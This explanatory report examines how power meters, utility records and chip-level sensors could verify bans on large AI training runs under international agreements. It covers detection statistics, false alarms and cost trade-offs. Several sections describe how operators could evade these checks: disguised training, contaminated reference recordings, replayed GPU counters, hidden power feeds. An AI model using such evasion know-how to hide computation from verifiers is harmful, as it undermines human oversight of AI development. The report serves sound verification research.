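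Phasor measurement units are fast enough, and according to Chatterjee and colleagues, years of use have shown that they measure oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz well. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes also looking for training in ordinary, slower telemetry, including jobs spread across several campuses with a shared cadence. But readings taken once a second can show a cadence's true frequency only if it is below 0.5 Hz, and readings taken every five seconds only if it is below 0.1 Hz.

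The equipment between the chips and the meter could also weaken the signal. Server power supplies shouldn't be a problem, since Cheerla reports that they stretch sudden changes to roughly 50 milliseconds, much shorter than a one-second cycle. In the simulations, equipment that halved the power swing near the cadence barely affected detection. Equipment that removed at least 90% of the swing near 1 Hz cut the detection rate to between 45% and 63%, and large energy storage could hide the cadence completely.

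### How evidence builds up over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a site that isn't training would trigger about three alarms a day, so a single alarm is weak evidence of training. But a large training run lasts for days or months, so a verifier can combine the results from many windows.

Kimpson and colleagues compare the score of each window with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no main training run. The share that score at least as high is called p. They turn it into a factor,

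evidence factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

and multiply the factors from successive windows. If p is 0.01, the evidence grows fivefold. If p is 0.25 it stays the same, and if p is 1 it halves. The verifier raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

For a site that isn't training, the factor averages 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the product has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the test raised three false alarms, close to the two expected. Training that nobody tries to hide can set off the test with ten minutes of data. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows multiplies the product by about 35, so two in a row are enough.

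The detector also works fairly well when the operator tries to disguise training. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise, and most of them failed. The strongest hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but with a full day of evidence the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it. Watching for longer wouldn't have caught most of the missed runs, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence didn't grow on average.

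Training with this disguise also took more computation. Kimpson and colleagues needed 93% more to train a small language model to the same quality, or 81% more after they adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a leading model could be much larger or smaller. An operator might also find a better disguise than the ones they tried.

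### Innocent loads that trigger the test

An alarm shows that a site's power has a persistent rhythm, but training isn't the only possible cause. A scientific program that alternates between calculating and communicating can produce the same pattern. So can inference, when requests arrive in regular waves or when a company runs a model over a large collection of stored texts in equal batches. The hardware can also create a rhythm. On one A100, the power controller caused fluctuations between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied.

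Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a power controller, a repetitive non-AI program and inference with regular waves of requests. They tested three classifiers on the recordings, all of which used more features than the path score alone. All three had separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they labeled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. Better software can't solve this completely, because any test based on power must produce the same result for two loads that draw power in exactly the same way.

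Watching for longer makes this kind of mistake more likely. If a rhythm unrelated to training gives a p-value of 0.01 in every window, the evidence grows fivefold each time and passes 1,000 after five windows, or 25 minutes. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that high scores at a site with no training occur independently by chance, but a power controller or a scheduled job can produce the same rhythm all day.

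The best remedy is for the verifier to record the site's power while it is known not to be training and set the threshold from those recordings. The verifier can also keep a list of the site's own periodic power fluctuations, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Both require the operator's cooperation.

An agreement may also permit fine-tuning or small training runs. These also produce rhythms in power use, and the detector doesn't measure how much computation a rhythm represents. A verifier would have to combine the detector's result with an estimate of computation from energy use, which is weak evidence if the operator is trying to cheat.

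### What measurements of real sites show

The best public evidence comes from a 100-megawatt data center in Dominion Energy's territory. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) investigated power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts that looked like a sign of growing grid instability. Engineers had noticed them after a nearby line went out of service, but about a year of phasor data, going back to the site's start in June 2024, showed that the data center had been producing similar oscillations all along. The outage had only pushed more of the flow onto one line.

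These measurements support several parts of the simulation. The swings were large and regular enough for ordinary grid instruments to detect, and the utility traced them to one of the site's two supply connections without the operator's help. Each pattern lasted at least several days. Some peaks stayed at one frequency while others drifted continuously, so a detector that can follow drift has a clear advantage. The instrument also has to be close to the site, because the swings split up among lines and transformers farther away. The nearest power plant showed no noticeable response.

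The frequencies fit less well. The main oscillation was at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024, and there was one at 0.4 Hz nearly a year after the site opened. The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, which is below both Ko and Zhu's range for training and the range that the detector searches.

Other sources also point to slower cycles. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 training jobs whose power swings repeated at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. Chatterjee and colleagues give 0.1 to 1 Hz as typical. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.05 to 1 Hz. One real-world trace in that paper swings between about 50% and 100% of the rated load at 1 Hz, which is deeper than the 30% drop in the simulations.

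The detector might still find some of these slower rhythms, because a cycle with abrupt steps also produces fluctuations at two, three and more times its basic frequency. If a 0.2 Hz cycle spends 70% of its time at high power, the fluctuation at 0.4 Hz, which is inside the search range, is 59% as large as the one at 0.2 Hz. Searching lower frequencies is more reliable but requires longer recordings. A 16-second frame holds fewer than two cycles at 0.1 Hz. A 160-second frame would hold 16, but a five-minute recording contains only two such frames, even with overlap, while an hour contains 44.

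Mishra and colleagues didn't identify the Virginia site's workload, so the rhythms could come from training, other synchronized computing or something else in the building. The recordings confirm that a large data center can have a rhythm like the one in the load model, but they can't show whether the detector can distinguish training from inference.

Existing recordings of known workloads are small in scale. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the power draw of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model, with dips when chips waited for results from elsewhere. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public dataset, includes fine-tuning on four H100s and inference on one, with a reading every 20 milliseconds. Such readings are frequent enough to check whether inference really lacks a steady rhythm, at least on a few chips. At a discussion hosted by NASPI (2026), a North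 American group that works on phasor measurements, attendees said that very few public load profiles come from actual data centers instead of test rigs.

Future sites may show weaker swings because grid companies have started to limit them. Southern Company, a US utility, limits a large load's fluctuations at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts, according to Cheerla. Texas's grid operator has proposed a ban on repeated changes of more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. NVIDIA has added adjustable limits to its GB200 chips that slow sudden changes in power and keep it from falling too low. An operator could therefore flatten the signal without intending to hide anything. Whether the detector would still work depends on the size of the remaining swing relative to everything else on the meter.

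The detector also assumes all the chips work in step. Training that lets groups of chips proceed at their own pace would produce a weaker cadence or none. In one simulation of such a run, the three classifiers detected the training in 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a real training run on many GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.

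## Checking declared work with sensors at the chip

A facility meter measures the combined power of thousands of chips, so it shows the power pattern the chips share during a large training run but little about any single chip. A sensor at one GPU can show within seconds what kind of work that chip is doing. In tests in 2026, software using such readings distinguished training from other work with 97–98% accuracy, but it did much worse against some disguises it had no examples of. A different procedure, which learns only what the permitted work looks like, caught nearly all the disguised training in its one test, but it depends completely on honest recordings of the permitted work. None of these tests involved more than eight GPUs.

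### Two ways to use the readings

In one procedure, the verifier runs many programs on its own chips, records the signal from each, and labels each recording as training, inference or something else. The verifier then trains a classifier on these recordings and applies it to signals from the operator's chips.

The other is a reference check, which needs no examples of training. The verifier records the operator's chips while they do the declared work, then flags any later reading that looks different.

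*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed the reference check because classifiers have two weaknesses. The operator's chips, models and software may differ from those in the classifier's training data, and a capable operator can adjust a training program until its signal no longer looks like training. A reference check is much more restrictive because hidden training has to look like one of a few specific jobs.

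Inspectors need temporary access to the operator's code to confirm that the declared work is really what is running during the recording. Under the proposal, they might have to live on site with restricted communication home so that they can't pass on what they learn. The operator could run harmless data during the recording if the data's subject makes little difference to the signal. Kimpson reports that Baker and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which the verifier records the permitted work on its own hardware. That avoids recording on the operator's machines, but the signal then has to match between the verifier's chips and the operator's.

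### How well classifiers recognize training

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a classifier on one H200, an Nvidia GPU from the same generation as the H100. They clamped a probe around its power cables to measure changes in current, and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. They made ten recordings of each model on each task and ten of each non-AI workload, for a total of 930.

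The classifier first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference. It uses 30 features of each recording, mostly the share of the fluctuations in different frequency ranges. It was 97% accurate on models it hadn't been trained on, compared with 55% for labeling every recording as training.

Training is recognizable mainly because the chip keeps updating the model's parameters, which it never does during inference. Each update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the current briefly drops. Nearly all of the useful signal is below 20,000 Hz. The classifier was still about 95% accurate with only 38,000 readings a second, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

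In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own counters instead of a probe. Once a second, they recorded nine values, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and labeled about 3% of non-training work as training. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, accuracy on undisguised work on that model was still above 99% in every case. A classifier fitted to a single consumer GPU did far worse, with accuracy often below 50% on data center chips, so a verifier needs recordings from a variety of hardware.

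Both teams also disguised training, and detection depended mainly on whether the classifier had examples of the disguise:

- Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise. The classifier detected all of them at 100% when it had examples of each. When they held out one family at a time, it detected 92.2% on average and 42.6% in the hardest case.
- Gargiulo and Kulp tried four. With the tested disguise held out, the classifier caught at least 99% of three of them and between 48% and 88% of the fourth. Adding a separate test for the brief drop during a parameter update raised the fourth to at least 98%.

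The 42.6% comes from a disguise that Rahman and Tajdari designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. They call this a disaster scenario, like a developer stealing the classifier from a government agency. Such knowledge may be closer to normal in an agreement between rival states, since each side would probably insist on inspecting the software used to judge it. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which might deter a company more than a government.

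A classifier can also mislabel honest work of a kind it wasn't trained on. Inference starts with "prefill", in which the model processes the request, followed by "decode", in which it generates the answer. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their data and applied them to new recordings from an H200. The version trained on examples of disguised training caught all three hidden training runs in one group, but it also labeled every window of declared prefill as training. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. Some of this may be due to differences in equipment, since the rebuilt classifier was only 91% accurate on the original recordings.

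### Why an outside probe is harder to falsify

The chip's own counters are accurate when nobody interferes with them. Enskat and Wiesner compared them with an external meter on two types of GPU. The two sets of readings rose and fell together almost exactly, differing by a constant amount that came from the rest of the computer.

Software under the operator's control reads the counters, so an operator could replay old readings from permitted work while running something else. Even a better classifier would not reveal this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy or tamper-evident way to monitor their use. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore assume protections that these GPUs lack. The verifier would need to read the counters through a channel the operator can't alter, with a hardware signature on each reading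 and proof that the monitoring software is unchanged.

Baker and colleagues doubt that AI chips will become secure enough soon. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits of a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate sensor is easier to secure because it can be simple and both sides can examine the design. Technicians can also add it to existing machines.

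The operator can change an untampered probe's readings only by changing the current that the chip draws, which means changing the work itself. The operator could still try to tamper with the probe, so the verifier needs seals and inspections. The readings could also reveal details of the operator's models, because researchers have used similar measurements to work out the structure of neural networks. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the devices and that the operator physically limit how much data they can send out.

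Measuring outside the chip can also show activity that the GPU's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power with a smart plug and compared it with the power the GPU reported. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary work but 180–230 watts during some disguises, because these kept the main processor busy.

The clamp-on probes in these studies respond only to changes in current, so they can't supply the energy reading that Kimpson and colleagues need to set an upper limit on the total number of hidden operations. A verifier who wants both measurements would also have to install a power meter.

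### A test of the reference check

In November 2026, Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of a reference check with an outside sensor. It used one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The declared work was the prefill, decode and idle time of a small language model with 168 million parameters. The check works in four steps:

1. It cuts the current into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each.
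2. It fits an "isolation forest" to windows of declared work. This method splits the data at random many times. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits and gets a high score.
3. It scores separate recordings of declared work and sets the threshold at the level that 5% of those windows exceed.
4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. The check raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

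The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows in every group, including five kinds of disguised training, although it was built without any examples of training. On the test day, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, which is too short a period to rule out a true rate of six an hour. Even the idle rate of one alarm in 8.35 hours would mean about 1,200 alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. A verifier would have to combine alarms from many chips or accept a slower response.

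A classifier that Kimpson fitted to the same GPU did nearly as well. It also found all 188 episodes, but it detected only 76% of windows in its weakest disguised run and raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of inference. The reference check's main advantage is therefore that the verifier doesn't have to collect examples of training or guess which disguises the operator will use.

An alarm from the reference check means that the work is undeclared, but the work may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI test programs, such as repeated matrix multiplications, the check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions and may have an innocent explanation.

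### How a bad reference makes the check fail

The reference consists of the recordings that the isolation forest learns from and the separate recordings used to set the threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving declared work out of these recordings or adding training to them.

| Forest learns from | Threshold set from | Alarms on declared work | Hidden or known training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
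| Decode | Decode | On for 99.97% of idle time | Flagged, but so is idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | None | All 188 hidden episodes missed |
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle, and 5% training | No increase | 0% of windows flagged in the hardest hidden run |
| Decode, prefill, idle, and 7% training | Decode, idle | No increase | 0% of windows flagged in an ordinary training run |

If a declared job is missing from both parts, the check raises alarms whenever the job runs. These alarms make monitoring useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing job.

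If the job is missing only from the recordings used to build the forest, nobody may notice. In Kimpson's test, the forest gave idle time high scores because it was unfamiliar. Those scores raised the threshold from 0.63 to 0.79, which was also above the scores for training. This could happen without cheating if inspectors forgot to record one of the jobs.

An operator can also cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. A small amount of training is enough because the scores for permitted and hidden work are close together. With a good reference, the lowest score in the hardest hidden run was 0.66, just above the threshold.

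A monitor that raises no alarm may have nothing to report or may not be working, so the verifier can test it by running a known training job and checking for an alarm. The check flagged every window of such a job with the complete reference, but only 0.17% of windows when the forest's recordings lacked idle time, so this test easily exposes that failure.

The test is much weaker against contamination. When training made up 5% of the threshold recordings, the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hardest hidden run completely. Undisguised training differs more from the declared work, so the check can still catch it after it has stopped catching better-hidden training. Similarly, with full training in 7% of the forest's recordings, the check missed other full training but still caught all of a lighter method that updates few parameters. A good test sample therefore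 has to resemble the training an operator would hide, and choosing one brings back some of the guesswork that the reference check was meant to avoid.

The more important safeguard is making sure the operator can't train during the recordings. The verifier should also record on several days. In a rough check, a reference made from four minutes of one decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same run. The verifier should keep some recordings of every declared job out of the reference and use them to check for false alarms.

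It is also unclear how finely a signal can separate one declared job from another. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a check trained only on power readings from Llama training runs. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to this reference, while inference was further from it. Such a check could support a claim that a chip is training a language model, but the similarity suggests that it might not detect a switch to a different language model.

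### What nobody has tested

Most of the evidence for outside probes comes from a single type of chip. Both studies with a probe used one H200. Rahman and Tajdari tested nine GPU models, but all were recent Nvidia products. Google's and Huawei's AI chips could behave differently.

The tests were also small. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on at most eight GPUs in one server. They detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. This is encouraging for larger systems, but leading models are trained on thousands of chips in many servers. No study has tried one probe on several GPUs at once. Fitting one sensor per server rack would take far fewer sensors than one per chip, but Baker and colleagues expect it to give larger errors.

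A commercial service would also be harder to record than one small model, because it may run dozens of models under changing demand and the reference has to include every declared job. Kimpson didn't test how much recording this would take, or whether hidden training becomes harder to detect as the range of permitted work grows.

The largest gap in these studies is their limited testing against operators who adapt to the detector. Kimpson didn't adapt the disguises to the reference check, and left out the type that most reduced detection in the two classifier studies. Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study their classifier, but they changed only the training program, not the low-level code that runs on the chip. A government trying to hide training could study the detector and change both the program and the low-level code.

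## Choosing what access to ask for, with a worked case

More access usually gives a better estimate, but it also gives the other side more reason to refuse. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI training, cites the history of arms control to warn that the strictest measures may make compliance less likely. A verifier should therefore base its request on the rule it has to check. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how many AI chips an actor owns can be checked without knowing what the chips do, so images, ownership records and visits may be enough, but a ban on large training runs requires at least a fast meter.

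### How the main proposals treat power monitoring

Shavit's design uses records from the chips instead of power readings. Each chip's built-in software would save a snapshot of the model's parameters at random times, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If an owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors who checked about 60 a year would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. Checking those chips would take far less work than fitting 100,000 sensors, but the design needs chips whose owner can't switch off the logging.

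In their 2024 catalog of ten verification methods, Wasil and colleagues include energy monitoring among those a state can use without the other side's consent. They call it "unproven in practice" and note that little work has been done on connecting energy data to training. An operator could evade monitoring by disguising a data center as another heavy user of electricity or by building it inside a power plant.

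Scher and Thiergart were cautious about recognizing training from power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they judge this "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state, though more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code. They also argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report still lists power draw as one way to classify work, alongside activity logs and re-running part of the work on trusted hardware. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

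Baker and colleagues give power sensors a larger role. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One layer combines sensors outside the chips, which estimate how much computing took place, with re-runs of samples of the declared work, which check what the operator says the computing was for. Baker and colleagues consider classifying work from power useful but too coarse to solve any part of the problem alone. They expect sensors to suit agreements under which a small share of undeclared computing is acceptable.

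*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Five include power monitoring to find hidden data centers, and four include measurements outside the chip to check known ones. The paper treats power monitoring as dependent on the utility's cooperation, which Wasil and colleagues do not. This is the safer assumption because a state can't count on stealing another country's grid data every month.

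*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would take major investment. That general conclusion doesn't establish how useful power data is. Based on recent measurements, Kimpson, Baker and Graham call a power meter promising for detecting training, but they conclude from a second study that power alone only weakly constrains the amount of computation.

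### What each level offers and costs

| Access | What it can answer | Main cost | How an operator could defeat it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | Capacity, and sometimes whether equipment is on | Images and analysts' time | Build underground or release heat into a lake | Little that isn't already in plain view |
| Utility and grid records | Facility power and when it changes | Consent from the utility or government | Generate power on site or share a meter with a factory | Busy periods and growth |
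| Installed meter | IT power, and probably whether a large training run is under way | A few meters and regular inspections | Hidden cables, tampering, smoothed or disguised loads | When training runs start and stop |
| Chip sensors | The kind of work on each chip | Up to one sensor per chip, plus reference recordings | Tampering, or work that imitates declared work | Possibly details of the models |

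Remote observation is useful because it doesn't require anyone's consent. A government can refuse an inspector, but it can't easily stop a satellite from passing overhead. Images also cover undeclared sites, which meters can't.

However, an image shows capacity much better than activity, and it works best on sites that nobody is hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues answer that concealment creates other risks for the state. For instance, few companies have built underwater data centers, so a state that wants one has to involve outsiders who might reveal it.

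An installed meter measures activity better, and the verifier can check that nobody has altered it. But the host can refuse the meter, or accept it and later expel the inspectors. An agreement can partly deal with this by making refusal a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Shavit makes the same point by comparing such refusals to those in financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt.

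A state that leaves the agreement openly won't care about that penalty. The verifier should therefore keep taking images while the meter is in place, so it has calibrated images to fall back on if the readings stop.

### Keeping the meter trustworthy

The formulas for hidden computation give valid limits only if nobody, including the operator, can forge the power readings, so the verifier has to protect the meter from the factory onward.

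The verifier fears that the operator will alter the meter, and the operator fears that the meter contains a spying or sabotage device. Baker and colleagues propose one simple, open design that both sides inspect. The operator could scan every meter before installation and take apart a random few. The verifier could use parts from suppliers it trusts and put the meter in a case that shows any attempt to open it.

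Nuclear inspectors already do much of this. Wasil and colleagues describe the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carry unique identifiers and reveal tampering. IAEA inspectors also read some instruments on site under the owner's supervision, so these instruments don't have to transmit anything.

Even a perfect meter misses power that reaches the computers by another route. Inspectors can compare the wiring with the building plans, ideally during construction, before walls and floors cover the cables. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. If a meter shows 40 megawatts but nearly all the cooling for a 100-megawatt site is running hard, an inspector should look for a second supply.

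Calibration is easier. Meters for large customers commonly have errors below 1%, which hardly matters for counting operations. Technicians can check the meters against a reference instrument or by connecting a load bank, a set of heaters with a known power draw that data center builders use to test electrical systems. After that, comparing the monthly total with the utility's bill would reveal most slow drift.

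### Protecting commercial secrets

A competitor could use a detailed power record to learn when a company started a training run, how often it failed and when it ended. Readings taken much more frequently from a single chip might reveal something about the model's design. Operators and governments have good reason to withhold both kinds of data.

The simplest protection is to share a result instead of the record. Software on the meter could report the month's energy and whether the site passed the training test each day. Baker and colleagues note that a yes or no gives away the least. A large model's parameters can take up terabytes, but a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm.

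This protection makes a surprising answer harder to investigate. One solution is to keep the full record at the site under both sides' seals and open it only in a dispute. Another, adapted from Shavit's plan for training records, is for the operator to keep the power record but immediately give the verifier a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the data. The verifier could later ask to see the data for a few randomly chosen days, in a room that both sides control, and check it against the code.

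The choice of meter also limits what information can leak. A meter just fast enough to recognize a large training run reveals far less about individual calculations than a probe at the chip.

### One 100-megawatt site at four levels

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and satellite images show a data center with cooling for about 100 megawatts of IT power. The verifier wants to know how many operations the site performed in a 30-day month.

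Shavit uses 10¹⁵ operations per second as the peak 16-bit rate of an H100, and *How to Catch a GPU* allows about a kilowatt for each one. The site could then hold about 100,000 H100s. If they average 25% of their peak rate,

operations = 100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ per second × 0.25 × 2.59 million seconds = 6.5 × 10²⁵

Each input could be wrong by some factor. To combine these factors, the verifier turns each one into a standard deviation in natural logarithms. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so

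standard deviation = ln(factor) ÷ 1.28

combined standard deviation = √(sum of the squared standard deviations)

The second formula assumes that the errors are independent. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for IT power gives 0.26. The other two factors are judgments. A factor of 1.7 in each direction for chip type gives 0.41 and is about as wide as the gap between Google's 2024 and 2026 buildings in Omaha. A factor of 3 for utilization gives 0.86 and covers 8% to 75%. Combined, the three values give 0.99, which is a factor of about 3.5 in each direction.

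| | Remote observation | Utility records | Installed meter | Chip sensors, honest operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power from cooling | 1.4 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| PUE | Not needed | 1.13 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Chip type | 1.7 | 1.7 | Known | Known |
| Server and wiring overhead | Included above | Included above | 1.1 | Included below |
| Utilization | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
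| Combined factor | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Best estimate | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 80% range | 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Question still open | Was the site busy? | Which chips, and were they training? | Does the declared work explain the energy? | Is there hidden work here or elsewhere? |

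With images alone, the range extends well above and below the limit of 10²⁶. Utilization accounts for about three quarters of the combined variance and the cooling estimate for only 7%. If the verifier replaced the cooling estimate with a perfect power reading but learned nothing about utilization, the uncertainty factor would fall only from 3.5 to 3.4.

Utility records help more than that because they show whether the site was busy. Suppose they show a steady 100 megawatts of facility power. At a PUE of 1.25, the servers drew 80 megawatts, as much as 80,000 H100s draw at full power. The verifier can now rule out a month of idling and raise its estimate of utilization at full power to 35%, within a factor of 2. But it still doesn't know which chips are inside or whether they were used for training.

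The verifier has to send people inside to install a meter, and here they find 100,000 H100s. In this example, learning the chip type narrows the range more than the better power reading does. The meter is on the servers' supply, so the estimate no longer depends on PUE. It also records a power pattern typical of training for nearly the whole month, which makes very low utilization unlikely.

The operator now declares one training run of 7 × 10²⁵ operations, safely below the limit. The meter's range includes that figure, but it also includes 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues suggest another check, which uses meters to count active chip-hours instead of operations:

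chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best realistic utilization)

All 100,000 chips were active for 720 hours, for a total of 72 million chip-hours. At 50% utilization, the declared run needs only 39 million. The other 33 million would allow another 6 × 10²⁵ operations at the same utilization, which would put the site over the limit. An honest operator with inefficient software would also fail this check. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help such operators run their work more efficiently, perhaps with compensation.

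If the operator is honest, calibrated sensors on every chip could reduce the verifier's error to about a factor of 1.2, which would put the whole range below the limit. If the operator may be cheating, the relevant figure is β. The site's 16-bit capacity for the month is 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so if the A100 results also held for H100s, a β of 1.16 would mean the operator could hide 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the limit. If all the extra conditions that Kimpson and colleagues consider were met, β would fall to 0.059 and the hidden amount to 1.5 × 10²⁵, but no verifier can yet meet them all.

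Sensors that recognize the type of work could also reduce this gap by flagging hidden training regardless of how much energy it uses. But the best result so far comes from one GPU running one small model.

Instruments at this site cannot detect work at another one. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far may have no traceable owner. An operator could also split a run among several declared sites to keep each one below the limit, so the verifier has to add up the estimates across sites.

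All these figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips used an 8-bit format and reached the same share of that format's peak speed, they would perform twice as many operations.

### False alarms across a thousand sites

A test that works well at one site can overwhelm a verifier that monitors a thousand. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues set for each five-minute window, a thousand sites with no large training run would produce

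1,000 sites × 288 windows × 0.01 = 2,880 false alarms a day

The daylong test is much better, with at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm at each site. If the verifier restarts it every day, a thousand sites produce an average of up to one false alarm a day, or 365 a year.

Restarting is necessary because the accumulated evidence at a site that isn't training typically shrinks by about 18% per window, falling to near 10⁻²⁴ after a day. After a month without a restart, even an undisguised training run would take about 39 hours to set off the alarm, instead of ten minutes.

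Inspectors could not visit 365 sites a year under rules like those of past treaties. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. Raising the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 would cut expected false alarms to about four a year. An undisguised run would then take 20 minutes to detect, though the test would probably miss more of the disguised ones. The verifier could instead wait for alarms on two consecutive days at one site. If false alarms on different days are independent, this would happen by chance about once every three years among a thousand sites.

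Neither change helps with false alarms from sites whose normal rhythms resemble training. If 2% of the sites were like this, those 20 sites could set off the alarm every day unless the verifier had recorded their normal rhythms beforehand.

Energy estimates can cause even more false alarms. Suppose the verifier flags any site whose 80% range includes 10²⁶ operations. If all thousand sites were compliant and like the one in the example, the verifier would flag every one, whether it used images, utility records or an installed meter.

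### What a flag should lead to

The verifier should ask the operator about a flag before making an accusation. Baker and colleagues list several responses, starting with a request for clarification, and cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides for this purpose. The operator of the 100-megawatt site might say that a new power controller causes the rhythm, and the verifier could then ask to see a recording with the controller switched off.

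If the explanation doesn't hold up, the verifier can investigate that site more closely, for example by opening the sealed power record, re-running a larger sample of the declared work or putting sensors on some of the chips. Shavit recommends the same general order, with less demanding checks prompting more demanding ones. An agreement should set out these steps so the operator knows what it has to provide and can't treat each request as a new negotiation.

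In a serious case, the verifier could ask the operator to shut down some or all of its computers during the investigation. The verifier can check this very well with power meters, because a switched-off site draws almost nothing and changing the number format can't hide a large load. A shutdown would be expensive for an innocent operator, so the verifier has good reason not to demand one after a single alarm.

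Some cases will stay ambiguous even after an investigation. If these cases never have consequences, an operator could build up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, to discourage this.
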